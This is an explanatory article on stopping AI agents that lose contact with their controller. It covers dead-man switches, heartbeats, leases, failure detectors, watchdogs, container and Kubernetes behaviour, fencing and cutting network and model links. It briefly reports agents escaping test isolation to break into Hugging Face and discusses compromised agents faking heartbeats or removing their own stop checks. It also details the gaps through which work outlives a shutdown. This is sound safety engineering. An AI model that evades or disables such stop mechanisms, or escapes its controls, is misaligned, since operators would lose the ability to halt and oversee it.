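# Automatic shutdown and independent stop authority for AI agents that lose contact with their controller

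## What are a dead-man switch and independent kill authority, and what problem do they address?

A dead-man switch stops a machine when an expected signal fails to arrive. Independent kill authority is the recognised right and the technical means to stop a machine without its cooperation. Both ideas come from older engineering. They matter for AI agents because organisations have begun to run groups of agents directed by another program, and shutting down that program does not reliably shut down the group.

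An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act in repeated steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes those steps as a loop of planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. The model, usually a large language model, does the planning. The software, called a harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or changing a file, and feeds the results back to the model. The controller, or orchestrator, is a program that assigns tasks to agents, supervises them and can start or stop them. It is often an agent itself. A sub-agent is an agent that an orchestrator or another agent has started. To change anything on another system, a sub-agent needs credentials, typically a token, which is a string of characters that a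 server accepts as proof that whoever presents it may read, write or deploy.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to patch a company's production code. Each sub-agent carries a one-hour token with write access to the code repositories, the pipeline that builds and tests the software, and the environments where it runs. Partway through, the orchestrator begins to generate patches that contain security flaws, and the operator terminates it. The 50 sub-agents continue to commit code, trigger builds and deploy the results until their tokens expire. If each commits once every ten minutes (an assumed rate), they would make 300 commits in a full hour.

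Deochake's scenario is invented, but its elements are common. An orphaned agent is one that keeps running after its controller has stopped or become unreachable. Deochake's narrower term, "zombie agent", covers only orphans whose credentials still work. The zombie window is the longest time those credentials can keep working after the controller stops, which is one hour in this scenario. An orphan whose token has expired may still use computing time and plan further edits, but the repository will reject its commits. An operator can therefore have orphans for a while without much harm, as long as the zombie window is short.

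### Why the sub-agents keep running

A program can keep running after the program that started it has ended. Each sub-agent runs as its own process, often on a different machine, and operating systems do not end a process because one on another machine has ended. Even on a single machine, a child process can outlive its parent unless a programmer has linked the two.

Developers often want agents to keep running after the user's program disconnects. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness in which a background service, separate from that program, owns the sessions of the main agent and its sub-agents. When the program disconnects, the sessions continue, and messages between agents wait in queues until their recipients become active again. This is useful for someone who wants to close a laptop in the evening and find the work finished in the morning.

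A sub-agent can also keep its permissions after it loses supervision. When one of the 50 sub-agents pushes a commit, the repository server checks the token but not whether the orchestrator that obtained it is still running. With ordinary tokens, the server has no way to check this.

Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop work it has already handed to other systems. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case in which a controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it, and sees the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but before the shutdown the task had put a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. A remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the transaction. The exit shows only that one process ended, and the cancellation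 receipt shows only that some endpoint accepted the request or tried to act on it. Revocation shows that the issuer no longer accepts one particular token, but other credentials derived from it may still work. In the coding example, a sub-agent could trigger a build a minute before its own process died, and the pipeline could still deploy it. The controls that ship with agent software do not reliably prevent this either. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that "cancel" and "timeout" often let actions already under way take effect afterwards.

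Reid and colleagues count orphaned sub-agents among the failures that can occur even when a single organisation governs every agent. They write that the sub-agents continue "invisibly and ungoverned". An orchestrator often holds the only convenient list of the agents it has started, so terminating it can also remove the operator's best way to find the 50 agents that remain.

### Sending a command, or withholding a signal

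Reid and colleagues recommend "recursive shutdown", in which an orchestrator that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to do the same. This is a kill switch, so it works only if a command is sent and arrives. An orchestrator that exits in good order can send the command, but not one that has crashed or that the operator has killed abruptly because it was misbehaving.

An operator could bypass the orchestrator and send the command to each sub-agent directly, but the arithmetic is unkind. Suppose each of 50 stop commands has a 99 per cent chance of arriving, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 arrive is 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 61 per cent. Roughly two times in five, at least one agent with write access would never receive the order. (Real network failures are not independent. One broken link tends to cut off many agents together, which makes a complete delivery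 likelier than this and a large failure likelier too.)

With a dead-man switch, the controller sends short messages, called heartbeats, at fixed intervals to show that it is still running, and the agents lose their ability to act when the heartbeats stop. In Deochake's proposed scheme, sub-agents can be terminated without receiving a kill signal, because servers refuse any agent that cannot present a recent heartbeat from its parent. A broken network, which would prevent a kill switch from working, therefore triggers a dead-man switch.

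The term "dead-man switch" comes from railways. Steam locomotives normally carried a fireman, who could usually stop the train if the driver collapsed. Electric trams and rapid-transit trains made it practical for the driver to work alone in the cab, so engineers fitted a handle or pedal that the driver had to hold down. Letting go cut the power and applied the brakes. The device failed in a fatal accident at Waterfall, south of Sydney, in 2003, when the driver died of a heart attack and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. Many modern trains also have a vigilance device, which sounds at intervals and applies the brakes unless the driver responds.

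Orchestrators can also have the Waterfall problem, since one may keep sending heartbeats on schedule while the work it hands out has gone badly wrong. In the 50-agent example, the faulty patches come first, and the orchestrator falls silent only because the operator terminates it. A dead-man switch would have done nothing during the faulty phase. Deochake states that the heartbeat scheme does not detect misbehaviour and relies on something outside it to notice the problem and shut the orchestrator down.

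Independent kill authority fills that role. It can be held by a person or by an independent monitor, which is a system that observes the agents but runs in a separate process with separate credentials. The monitor can use fixed rules or another AI model. Independence matters because the orchestrator ordinarily has the power to stop the sub-agents, and in the example the orchestrator is what has gone wrong. The monitor stops the orchestrator on evidence of misbehaviour, and the dead-man switch then stops the 50 sub-agents without anyone having to find them.

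The words "without its cooperation" in the definition also exclude a common substitute, instructing the agent to stop. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, in Homeland Security News Wire, points out that a stop instruction is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools. The article proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells a team of agents working together to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing.

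### An alert is not a stop

Software engineers already use "dead-man switch" for a weaker mechanism that only alerts a person when an expected message doesn't arrive. For example, a nightly backup sends a message each time it finishes, and if none arrives by morning, a monitoring service e-mails whoever is on duty.

The smart-home system in *HearthNet* (2026) uses this kind of detection. Its agents publish periodic heartbeats, and a root agent marks any agent that misses two intervals in a row as unresponsive, then tries to reassign its unfinished tasks where it safely can. Marking an agent as unresponsive does not stop it, so an agent that has lost its connection but not crashed may keep working. The heartbeats also go from the workers to the controller, so they help the controller detect dead workers but don't help in the 50-agent case, where the controller is dead and nothing is receiving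 the workers' messages.

This section covers the mechanism that ends an agent's ability to act. An alert can lead to a stop if the person who receives it decides to use a kill switch, but that stop depends on the person being awake and reachable, and on the command arriving.

### What "kill switch" runs together

The phrase "kill switch" became common in politics after July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got past the controls isolating them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. People often use the phrase to mean different things, and it covers at least three separate questions.

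One question is what can be stopped. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, and as Axios put it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), "There's no single plug to pull." The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, lists limits on user access and on computing power, disabling a capability, suspension and full shutdown as separate measures. An operator of the 50 coding agents could end their processes, revoke their tokens, cut their network access or block the link to the servers that run their model. Gulf News, in *AI’s kill switch*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to cover the network and the model link as well as the agents' own processes. The operator could also freeze the repository, which would block commits from all 50 agents without the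 need to locate them, but would also block every human programmer in the company. None of these measures undoes what has already happened. For example, Gulf News notes that if an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment.

Who has the authority to stop an agent depends partly on what there is to stop. In *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, IT Brew asks whether the button belongs to the software vendor or to the customer's chief information officer. The vendor of a model can cut off the model but usually has no power over the customer's repository, while the customer can cut off access to the repository but usually has no power over the model itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC advises deciding before deployment who owns an agent system, who monitors it and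 who can stop it. Kill authority requires both permission to stop the agent and the access needed to do so. An engineer who has full access may still hesitate for an hour without permission, and a manager who lacks access has to call the engineer. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that people who review agents' work can approve things but cannot meaningfully intervene unless they can stop an agent or revoke its access.

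A dead-man switch is simple to automate because it triggers only when an expected signal stops arriving, whereas a monitor has to judge behaviour, which takes time. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports at second hand that OpenAI told members of Congress its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert. At the commit rate assumed earlier, the 50 sub-agents would make 150 commits in that time. According to Axios, OpenAI's stated aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove both the wait and the human check.

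### False stops and missed stops

Any mechanism that determines when to stop an agent can shut it down unnecessarily (a false stop) or fail to shut it down when needed (a missed stop). A late stop counts as a missed stop until the agent stops.

Automatic stops can cut off legitimate agents. In one experiment in *Optional Traps* (2026), a tripwire cut off a legitimate agent that already held the correct key but had picked up and used a planted one. A dead-man switch can also stop a legitimate agent during a network partition, when both sides are running but cannot reach each other. Under Deochake's scheme, a server cannot tell whether an agent's parent is healthy but cut off or has been revoked by the operator, so it refuses the agent in both cases. Wrongly stopping a whole AI model could do great harm. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro, for *Preparing for an AI 'kill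 switch'*, that a switch "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards" could itself cause disruption and economic harm. A vendor has reasons to say so, but businesses that rely on one model for their daily work would clearly notice if it were shut off.

With a given quality of evidence, reducing either false stops or missed stops increases the other. Tolerating a longer silence before the switch acts prevents some false stops but lengthens every real emergency, and requiring a second person's approval has similar effects. The right balance depends on the loss each error would cause. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence so far, that a stop is needed, let *M* be the loss from a missed stop and let *F* be the loss from a false one. Stopping has the lower expected loss when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed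 stop would cause 20 times as much loss as a false one, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

At the threshold itself, though, about 20 of every 21 stops would be false, and the people whose work the switch keeps interrupting may not tolerate it. On motorboats, the dead-man switch is a cord that runs from the driver to the engine cut-out. Some drivers find it a nuisance and tie it to the boat instead, and people have died as a result.

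## How can an agent tell that its controller has gone?

An agent can't be certain that its controller has gone. When the agent has received nothing for 30 seconds, the controller may have crashed, or it may be running on an overloaded machine and about to send its next message late. It may also be working normally on the far side of a broken network link, still supervising the agents it can reach. These cases look the same to the agent. Sending the controller a question doesn't reliably distinguish them, because the question and answer would have to cross the same network, and a missing answer could have any of the same causes.

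So a dead-man switch has to act on a guess about whether the controller has gone. Its designer can choose how long the agent waits before guessing and how much damage a wrong guess does.

### Failure detectors

Computer scientists had been working on this guess for decades before anyone ran AI agents. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) treats it formally, and designers of agent protocols still cite the paper. It considers asynchronous systems, which have no upper limit on how long a message may take or how long a program may need for its next step. In such a system, no timeout is long enough to establish that a program has crashed, because it might respond a second later. Earlier researchers had proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement among programs in an asynchronous system if even one of them may crash. Chandra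 and Toueg attribute this to the difficulty of telling a crashed program from one that is only "very slow".

Instead of requiring certainty, each program consults a failure detector, a component that lists the programs it suspects have crashed and that may be wrong. A useful detector needs both completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that every crashed program eventually stays on the list permanently. Accuracy limits how often the detector suspects programs that are still running. Both matter because a detector could be complete by always suspecting every program, or accurate by never suspecting any. In a dead-man switch, a lapse in completeness means the agent keeps running after its controller has gone, and a lapse in accuracy means it stops while the controller is still there.

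In the simple implementation they sketch, every program regularly sends the others a message to show that it is alive. If one program receives nothing from another within a timeout, it adds the silent program to its list. If a message arrives later, it removes the program from the list and lengthens the timeout so that the same delay won't cause another mistake. In a truly asynchronous system the mistakes could continue forever, but in most real systems the timeout eventually exceeds the delays.

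If a dead-man switch uses the growing timeout, its designer has to set a maximum. Each extension adds time in which an agent may run without a controller, and a bad network, or someone who deliberately delays messages, could keep extending the timeout.

Deochake describes the heartbeat scheme for agent credentials as an "eventually perfect" detector in Chandra and Toueg's terms. Such a detector eventually suspects every controller that has stopped and no controller that is still sending heartbeats. The second guarantee holds only while the heartbeats get through, so during a long network partition the detector will suspect a controller that is still sending them.

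The harm a wrong suspicion does depends on how the system responds to it. In Chandra and Toueg's algorithms, a suspected process keeps taking part, so a mistake can delay the work but can't corrupt it. They contrast this with Isis, an older toolkit for building fault-tolerant systems. When the Isis detector wrongly suspected a running process, the toolkit removed that process from all its groups, in effect forcing it to crash. This made the detector appear perfect to the application, because every process it suspected was soon gone. The approach required a long timeout, over 10 seconds in the version current in 1996, and Chandra and Toueg warn that too many premature timeouts could shut down the whole system. They write that their own algorithms could use timeouts near the average delay, whereas a system like Isis has to set them near the worst case.

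A dead-man switch is much closer to Isis, because it treats a suspicion as a fact. The agent stops itself when it suspects that its controller has gone, and somebody has to restart it if the suspicion was wrong.

### Leases

With a lease, an agent does not, in a sense, have to guess whether its controller has gone. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over some property for a limited time, and applies the idea to files. A workstation that keeps its own copy of a file from a central server needs to know that the copy is still current, so the server promises not to change the file for, say, 10 seconds without the workstation's approval. The workstation can use its copy without asking until the 10 seconds are up, and then it has to check with the server. If someone wants to change the file while a leaseholder is unreachable,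 the server waits until the lease has run out and then makes the change.

The method works without the server ever determining whether the silent workstation crashed or lost its connection. Gray and Cheriton describe it as relying on the ability to "draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication".

Under a lease, the controller would grant an AI agent the right to act for 30 seconds and keep renewing it. If a renewal doesn't arrive, for whatever reason, the right lapses. The agent, or preferably a server the agent is trying to use, only has to check whether the permission is still valid, which it can do with a clock. A lease does not reduce false stops. Whether the agent should shut down at once or do something milder when the lease lapses is a separate choice.

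The 1989 paper describes a refinement that is close to what an operator of 50 sub-agents would want. Some files, such as standard commands, are on every workstation and rarely change. The server can renew the leases on these files by broadcasting to all workstations at regular intervals. To change such a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the old leases to expire. It doesn't have to contact the workstations that hold leases or keep a list of them.

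Leases replace the dependence on messages with a dependence on clocks. Gray and Cheriton calculate the time for which the holder can safely rely on a lease as

*t*ₕ = max(0, *t* − *m* − *ε*)

where *t* is the term the server grants, *m* is the time the lease takes to reach the holder and *ε* is an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. If the controller grants 30 seconds, delivery takes 0.2 seconds and the clocks may differ by 1 second, the agent should count on 28.8. Errors beyond the allowance are not equally bad in both directions. An agent with a fast clock stops early, which is a false stop. An agent with a slow clock keeps acting after the controller believes the lease has lapsed, and if the controller has started a replacement by then, two agents are at work on one task. Gray and Cheriton consider such clock failures much rarer than crashes or lost messages.

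They also found that short leases added little overhead. With file-access data from a research operating system called V, a 10-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies current to a tenth of what checking at every use would have needed. The server's total traffic was only 4.5 per cent higher than with a lease that never expired. This is encouraging, but it can't settle how long an AI agent's lease should last. They weighed messages and delays and assumed failures were too rare to affect the average, but failures are the main thing to weigh with a dead-man switch.

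### Which way the heartbeat travels

Heartbeats from a controller to its agents can serve as permission to continue, much like the broadcast renewals. Most heartbeats in agent software, however, go from the agent to the controller or to a monitoring service. These don't provide a dead-man switch, because the agents don't lose permission to continue when the controller goes silent.

Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for agent heartbeats in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*. Agents report their condition to a status server, where dashboards and other programs can read it. The protocol is a draft (version 0.1, October 2026) that no standards body has endorsed. Each agent declares an interval between 1 and 300 seconds, and any report it sends about itself counts as a heartbeat. If 2.5 intervals pass without one, the server must mark the agent "unreachable" and notify the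 programs watching it. The rule tolerates one lost heartbeat but not two in a row, and the extra half interval allows for late messages. In the paper's example, the server marks a web-browsing agent with a 10-second interval as unreachable 25 seconds after its last report. At the longest interval, this would take twelve and a half minutes.

As in *HearthNet*, the mark does not stop the agent, and the agent's next report restores its former status. Before or after marking the agent, the server may also request a web address that the agent registered in advance. If the agent answers, it is running and the fault is probably in its reporting, but a lack of response shows very little.

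A timeout can't catch an agent that is stuck or compromised but still reporting, so Gosmar and colleagues treat those cases separately. For stuck agents, they propose a counter that rises with every completed step, such as a model call or a tool call. If the agent has work in progress and the counter hasn't moved for a period the agent declared beforehand, the server marks it "stalled". A compromised agent can send well-formed heartbeats and false reports indefinitely, so the protocol lets an operator or a guardrail program mark it as quarantined, and the agent can't clear that mark itself. The operator can also revoke the credential the agent uses to send reports, after which the agent will show up as unreachable. Revoking that credential doesn't remove any separate access the agent has, such as write access to a code repository.

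In *HearthNet*, the root agent marks a manager agent as unresponsive after two missed intervals. (The paper gives the default as 60 seconds, which could be the length of one interval or of both.) The root agent can find out sooner if a crash closes the manager agent's connection, because the agents communicate through a broker, a program that relays messages and announces when a connection drops unexpectedly. But the broker can't detect whether an agent that is still connected is still working. Its announcements also wouldn't reliably warn that the root agent had gone, because in the tested system the broker ran on the same Mac mini as the root agent, so a power cut would stop both.

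The system also has a signal from controller to agent that could work as a dead-man switch, though the paper doesn't describe it as one. A manager agent needs a lease for every command that changes a device. The root agent issues each lease for a short period, and the software attached to the device refuses any command without a valid one. If the root agent failed, the managers could get no new leases, and their control over lights and speakers should end when the old ones expired. The reported tests don't show this directly, because they restart a manager rather than the root agent. But in those tests, with four agents and about ten devices, the system rejected all five stale commands and all five uses of an expired or invalid lease, and it rejected no valid command.

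### How long to wait

Let *D* be the interval between the controller's heartbeats and *p* the probability that any one of them gets lost or arrives too late to count. The agent stops after *k* misses in a row. If the losses are independent of one another, a false stop requires one heartbeat that arrives followed by *k* that don't. One heartbeat falls due every *D* seconds, so each agent suffers false stops at a rate of about

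*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)/*D*

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, each expecting a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and 1 per cent of the heartbeats go missing. Together the agents expect 8.64 million heartbeats a day.

| Misses before stopping | False stops a day among 1,000 agents | Time the agents run on after the controller dies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 855 | 10–20 seconds |
| 3 | 8.6 | 20–30 seconds |
| 4 | 0.09 | 30–40 seconds |
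| 5 | 0.0009 | 40–50 seconds |

Requiring one more missed heartbeat before the agent stops adds 10 seconds of waiting and divides the number of false stops by 100. The time in the last column varies because the controller may fail just before a heartbeat is due or just after sending one.

The Agent Status Protocol's rule belongs in the top row, since two consecutive lost heartbeats trigger it. At these rates it would mark 855 healthy agents as unreachable every day. These false marks do little harm because the next heartbeat clears each one about five seconds later, but stopping the agents instead would make the system unusable. A loss rate of one per cent is probably pessimistic for this protocol, because it uses ordinary web requests and the network software resends missing packets. An engineer who attaches a shutdown to a monitoring tool's timeout is likely to get a switch that people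 soon disable.

The low false-stop rates in the lower rows assume that heartbeats are lost independently. A failed router or a bad configuration change can block heartbeats from many agents at once. If a 40-second outage affects all 1,000 agents, each misses four heartbeats in a row, and the four-miss rule stops them all. The formula predicts about 31 false stops a year under that rule, but one such outage a year raises the total to about 1,031. Deochake's simulated false-denial rates for signed heartbeats also assume independent losses.

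Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, proposed measuring a detector by how fast it detects real failures and how well it avoids false alarms, in networks where delays and losses follow probability distributions. *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* (2003) examines losses that come in runs. It notes that these measures apply to a detector in its steady state, when the probabilities governing its behaviour have stopped changing. Fixed probabilities poorly describe a network that works for months and then fails briefly.

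Sending heartbeats more often helps only with scattered losses. If heartbeats come every 5 seconds and an agent stops after missing six, it still waits no more than 30 seconds, and at the same loss rate all 1,000 agents together would have about one false stop in 160 years. The 40-second outage would still stop them all. To get through it, they would have to wait longer than 40 seconds or receive heartbeats by a route that doesn't depend on the failed link. An operator choosing a timeout therefore learns more from the lengths of past outages than from the average loss rate.

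Waiting has a price as well, and the two can be set against each other. Let *F* be the cost of a false stop, *λ* the rate at which the controller really dies, and *h* the harm an agent does per second while it runs on without one. Waiting for one more miss after the *k*th is worthwhile, if losses are independent, as long as

*F* · *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)²/*D* > *λhD*

The left side is the benefit of fewer false stops and the right side is the extra harm. Nobody knows *h* precisely, but one of Deochake's experiments gives a rough idea of how active agents are after they lose their controller. Five worker agents with ordinary tokens made 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds after the orchestrator was killed, or about 0.8 calls per agent per second. At that rate, 1,000 agents would make about 7,800 calls in every additional 10 seconds.

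If the controller dies once in 30 days, going from three misses to four avoids about 254 false stops in that time but allows 7,800 more unsupervised calls, or 31 for each false stop avoided. Most operators would probably accept that. Going from four to five allows another 7,800 calls but avoids only two or three false stops. That is about 3,100 calls for each one, which is much harder to justify. The case for the fifth miss depends almost entirely on the yearly 40-second outage, which the simple formula leaves out. Waiting for a fifth miss would keep 1,000 agents from stopping at once during that outage, and including it lowers the figure to roughly 90 calls per false stop avoided.

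The number of calls is an imperfect measure of harm. If the orchestrator crashed by accident, most of those 7,800 calls would be work the agents were supposed to do, but if an operator killed it because it was handing out faulty patches, many of them would make things worse. The agents can't tell which has happened, so the timeout has to suit both cases. Agents that only read documents can have a longer timeout than agents that deploy code.

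### A running controller may not be supervising

Like the pedal at Waterfall, a heartbeat that arrives on time proves only that something is still sending the signal. It doesn't prove that any person or program is monitoring the agents.

Part of the problem is how heartbeats are programmed. The easiest way to send them is from a timer in its own thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest, but that timer can keep running while the main part of the program is blocked. Gosmar and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent send heartbeats from its main work loop, and the advice applies at least as well to a controller. Their progress counter would also help, since it would show no progress if a controller had stopped handing out work. But the counter measures activity, so it would not detect an orchestrator that was issuing flawed patches at full speed.

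A stricter design would make each heartbeat depend on an act of supervision. The controller might send the next one only after it had read the agents' latest reports, or after a person had acknowledged a summary of them. The leases in *HearthNet* come closer to this than a timed heartbeat does, because the root agent grants each lease only after checking the specific command against the current state of the house, the user's wishes and a written policy. In that system, each step that involved a language model typically took between 1 and 5 seconds. An agent working at the pace of Deochake's five workers, making a tool call about every 1.3 seconds, would take about two to five times as long to do its work if every call had to wait for such a check. Even with these checks, a root agent that had misunderstood the situation could approve the wrong commands.

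Gosmar and colleagues describe "sentinel" agents that monitor other agents and send their own heartbeats. They recommend that when a sentinel's heartbeats stop, a coordinating agent treat the gap as an event in its own right, for example by marking the agents that sentinel was monitoring as restricted until monitoring resumes. This is the closest their protocol comes to a dead-man switch, because an agent's standing then depends on its still being monitored. This safeguard works only while the coordinating agent is running, and another program has to enforce the restriction.

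## How does lost contact lead to a complete stop?

When a heartbeat timeout expires, some software still has to act on it to stop the agent. That software can run inside the agent, elsewhere on the same machine, in the network or at the link to the model. The further it is from the agent, the harder it is for a faulty agent to interfere with it. No single position is enough to stop everything, because a process, a network connection and a queued job can each outlast the others.

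Suppose the 50 coding agents run on ten machines, five on each. The orchestrator sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and an agent should stop after missing three.

### Stops inside the agent

The weakest way to make an agent stop when it loses contact is an instruction in the prompt, such as "stop work if you have heard nothing from the orchestrator for 30 seconds". The model has no clock and takes in nothing between calls, so it can follow this only if the harness includes the time of the last heartbeat in its input. Even then, the model has to put the instruction ahead of its task. On a long job the instruction may disappear, because many harnesses compress older material to fit the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. If the model loses or ignores the instruction, everything the agent was doing continues. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance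 on Agentic AI Security*, the National Cyber Security Centre's interim guidance of August 2026 advises that critical instructions may need repeating and warns "do not rely on prompting alone".

A check in the harness works without the model's cooperation. Before each tool call, ordinary code measures the time since the last heartbeat and exits if it is over 30 seconds. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that checking permissions only at the start isn't enough in long chains of delegation, because a revocation has to interrupt agents mid-task.

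The harness check runs only once per pass through the loop. If an agent starts a 20-minute test run just before its 30 seconds are up, the check doesn't run again until the tests finish. A separate timer could cancel the tests, but in Khan's trials of agent frameworks, cancelled actions often took effect anyway. The check also stops only the loop, so a test server that the agent started in the background keeps running. If the agent can run commands under the same user account as its harness, it can probably edit or remove the check.

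### Supervisors and watchdog timers

A watchdog timer counts down and triggers an action if it reaches zero. A program that is running normally keeps resetting it. The timer runs outside the program, so it still works if the program freezes.

Most Linux machines have a software version in systemd, the program that starts and supervises background services. An administrator can require a service to send systemd a short message at least every 30 seconds. If the messages stop, systemd ends the service and, by default, every other process in the same control group, which is the kernel's record of the processes belonging to that service. This stops the background test server, even if its immediate parent has already exited, but not work that the agent handed to another service. For example, if the agent used the machine's container service to run the tests, they belong to that service's control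 group and keep running.

This watchdog normally monitors the agent, so it would not detect that the orchestrator had failed. To turn it into a dead-man switch, the programmer has to make the reset message depend on the orchestrator's heartbeat. A small separate program could receive the heartbeats, check that they are genuine and reset the timer. If the agent's own code did this, a faulty agent could keep the timer from running out.

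Administrators usually install watchdogs to keep services available, so they often configure systemd to restart whatever the watchdog has stopped. Restarting is the wrong response for an orphaned agent, but the setting is easy to overlook because it is right for almost everything else on the machine.

The supervisor, systemd, can freeze too, so many machines have a hardware watchdog that systemd can reset at intervals. If systemd hangs, the watchdog reboots the machine. This ends every process on it, but any service configured to start at boot will start again.

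### Parent-death signals and containers

A Linux process can also have the kernel, the core of the operating system, send it a chosen signal when its parent process ends. If that signal is the kill signal, which no program can catch or ignore, the process ends at once. The parent doesn't have to do anything, so this works even when an orchestrator crashes without warning.

The Linux manual's *PR_SET_PDEATHSIG(2const)* page lists conditions that make the mechanism less dependable. A process's children don't inherit the setting. If an agent sets it and then starts a build script, the orchestrator's death ends the agent but not the script, unless the script made the same request for itself. The kernel also clears the setting when the process changes its effective user identity or runs a program that has special privileges. An agent that runs its work through such a program can lose the protection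 without any error message.

If the parent has already died when the child requests the signal, the kernel normally doesn't send it. However, if a subreaper (a process that adopts orphans) is still alive above the child, its later death can trigger the signal. A careful programmer therefore has the child check who its parent is immediately after making the request.

The signal can also cause a false stop. The kernel treats the thread that created the child as the "parent". According to the Linux manual, the kernel sends the signal when that thread ends, even if the rest of the parent process is still running. If an orchestrator uses a short-lived thread to start each of fifty agents, all fifty could start normally and be stopped moments later, even though the orchestrator is healthy.

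Even when a programmer gets all of this right, the signal only reaches processes on the same machine. In the example, that means at most the five agents that share a machine with the orchestrator. The signal also isn't sent when the orchestrator freezes, because a frozen process hasn't died.

Containers stop child processes more reliably. A container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest of the machine, usually with its own process numbering. When the first process in a container ends, the kernel kills all the others, including any build scripts. Files on shared storage remain, and jobs that the agent submitted elsewhere keep running. The container may also restart if the software managing it is configured to keep it running.

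### When the machine itself is out of reach

Companies that run many containers often manage them with Kubernetes, which spreads them over a cluster of machines. Its control plane assigns containers to machines. On each machine, a program called the kubelet carries out those assignments and sends heartbeats back to the control plane.

Suppose the network link between the control plane and one of the ten machines fails. In under a minute, the control plane marks the machine as unreachable. By default, it marks the five agents there for deletion five minutes later. But only the kubelet on that machine can end them, and the deletion request can't reach it. The control plane lists the agents as "terminating" while they keep working. If only that link has failed, the agents can still push commits. At one commit every ten minutes each, they would make 30 an hour.

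Meanwhile, Kubernetes may make the situation worse. For the most common type of workload, it starts five replacements on other machines to bring the total back to 50. This leaves 55 agents running, with the five replacements duplicating the work of the five originals. For workloads that can't tolerate duplicates, Kubernetes waits for confirmation that the old copy is gone before starting a new one. An administrator can force the deletion instead of waiting, but this removes Kubernetes's record of the copy without confirming that the process has ended.

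The kubelet's heartbeat renews a record that Kubernetes calls a lease. If the lease expires during an outage, the kubelet keeps its containers running and restarts any that crash, because most operators would rather have a website stay up than go down with the control plane.

### Fencing

Designers of high-availability clusters faced the same problem with databases. If a cluster loses contact with the machine running a database and starts a second copy elsewhere, both copies may write to the same disk and corrupt it. The cluster therefore first blocks the unreachable machine from the shared resources, a step engineers call fencing.

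In power fencing, the cluster switches the machine off through a remotely controlled power supply or a management chip, preferably on a separate network. Storage fencing leaves the machine running but blocks its writes to the shared disks. Another method gives each new grant of control a higher number than the last. The storage records the highest number it has received and rejects any write with a lower one, so a machine that resumes with an old grant can do no damage.

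The cluster has to wait for confirmation that the lost machine is off before it restarts the machine's services elsewhere. Pacemaker, a widely used open-source cluster manager, by default waits until the fencing device reports success. If the same failure has cut off the power controller, the services stay down until someone intervenes. Kubernetes leaves this confirmation largely to people. After checking that a machine is off, an administrator can mark it as out of service, and Kubernetes then releases its storage and moves its work.

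A hardware watchdog allows fencing without any message to the lost machine. The machine resets its watchdog timer only while it is in contact with the cluster, so if contact fails, the timer runs out and the watchdog reboots the machine. The cluster waits for the length of the timeout plus a margin, then treats the machine as stopped. This works like a lease, and the same caution about clocks applies.

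The most useful fence for the five unreachable agents is probably at the code repository. If the repository refuses connections only from their machine, the other 45 agents and the human programmers can keep working, which a freeze of the whole repository would prevent. The fence protects only the repository, however, so the operator has to put up another for every other system the agents can change.

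### Cutting the network and the model link

If all of an agent's traffic passes through one gateway, closing the gateway cuts the agent off from all outside systems at once. This is one way to follow the National Cyber Security Centre's advice on cutting network and model links. Turner quotes the agency as wanting organisations to "always be able to 'pull the plug'". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, which the agency published on 20 August.

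Several of the agency's other recommendations determine whether pulling the plug will work. It advises denying network connections by default and allowing only those an agent needs. The operator then knows every route that has to be closed, whereas an agent with open internet access may have routes that nobody listed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency also recommends separating, where possible, the agents, their supporting infrastructure and the servers that run the model. If they all share one machine or network switch, the operator can't easily cut one connection and keep the others for the investigation.

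An operator can close the gateway by command, or build it as a dead-man switch that forwards traffic only while heartbeats arrive. Either way, local work can continue, and so can requests that outside systems have already accepted. Open connections may also stay open, because many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections. For example, if an operator blocks the repository during a long upload, the upload may still finish unless the firewall also drops existing connections.

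Cutting the link to the model leaves the harness without new decisions. Most agents would run out of instructions within seconds if they worked at the pace of Deochake's workers. But one response from a model can contain several tool calls, and the harness may complete all of them. A script that the agent has already launched can keep running without the model. Some harnesses also switch to a second model provider when the first fails, so the operator has to cut that link too.

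Cutting an agent's outside network connection does not always cut it off from its model. At the highest of the four levels of network restriction that Turner describes, an agent has no external network access and uses a locally hosted model, so it can plan and run commands on whatever it can reach without an outside connection. To stop it, the operator has to stop the model server or block the local link to the model.

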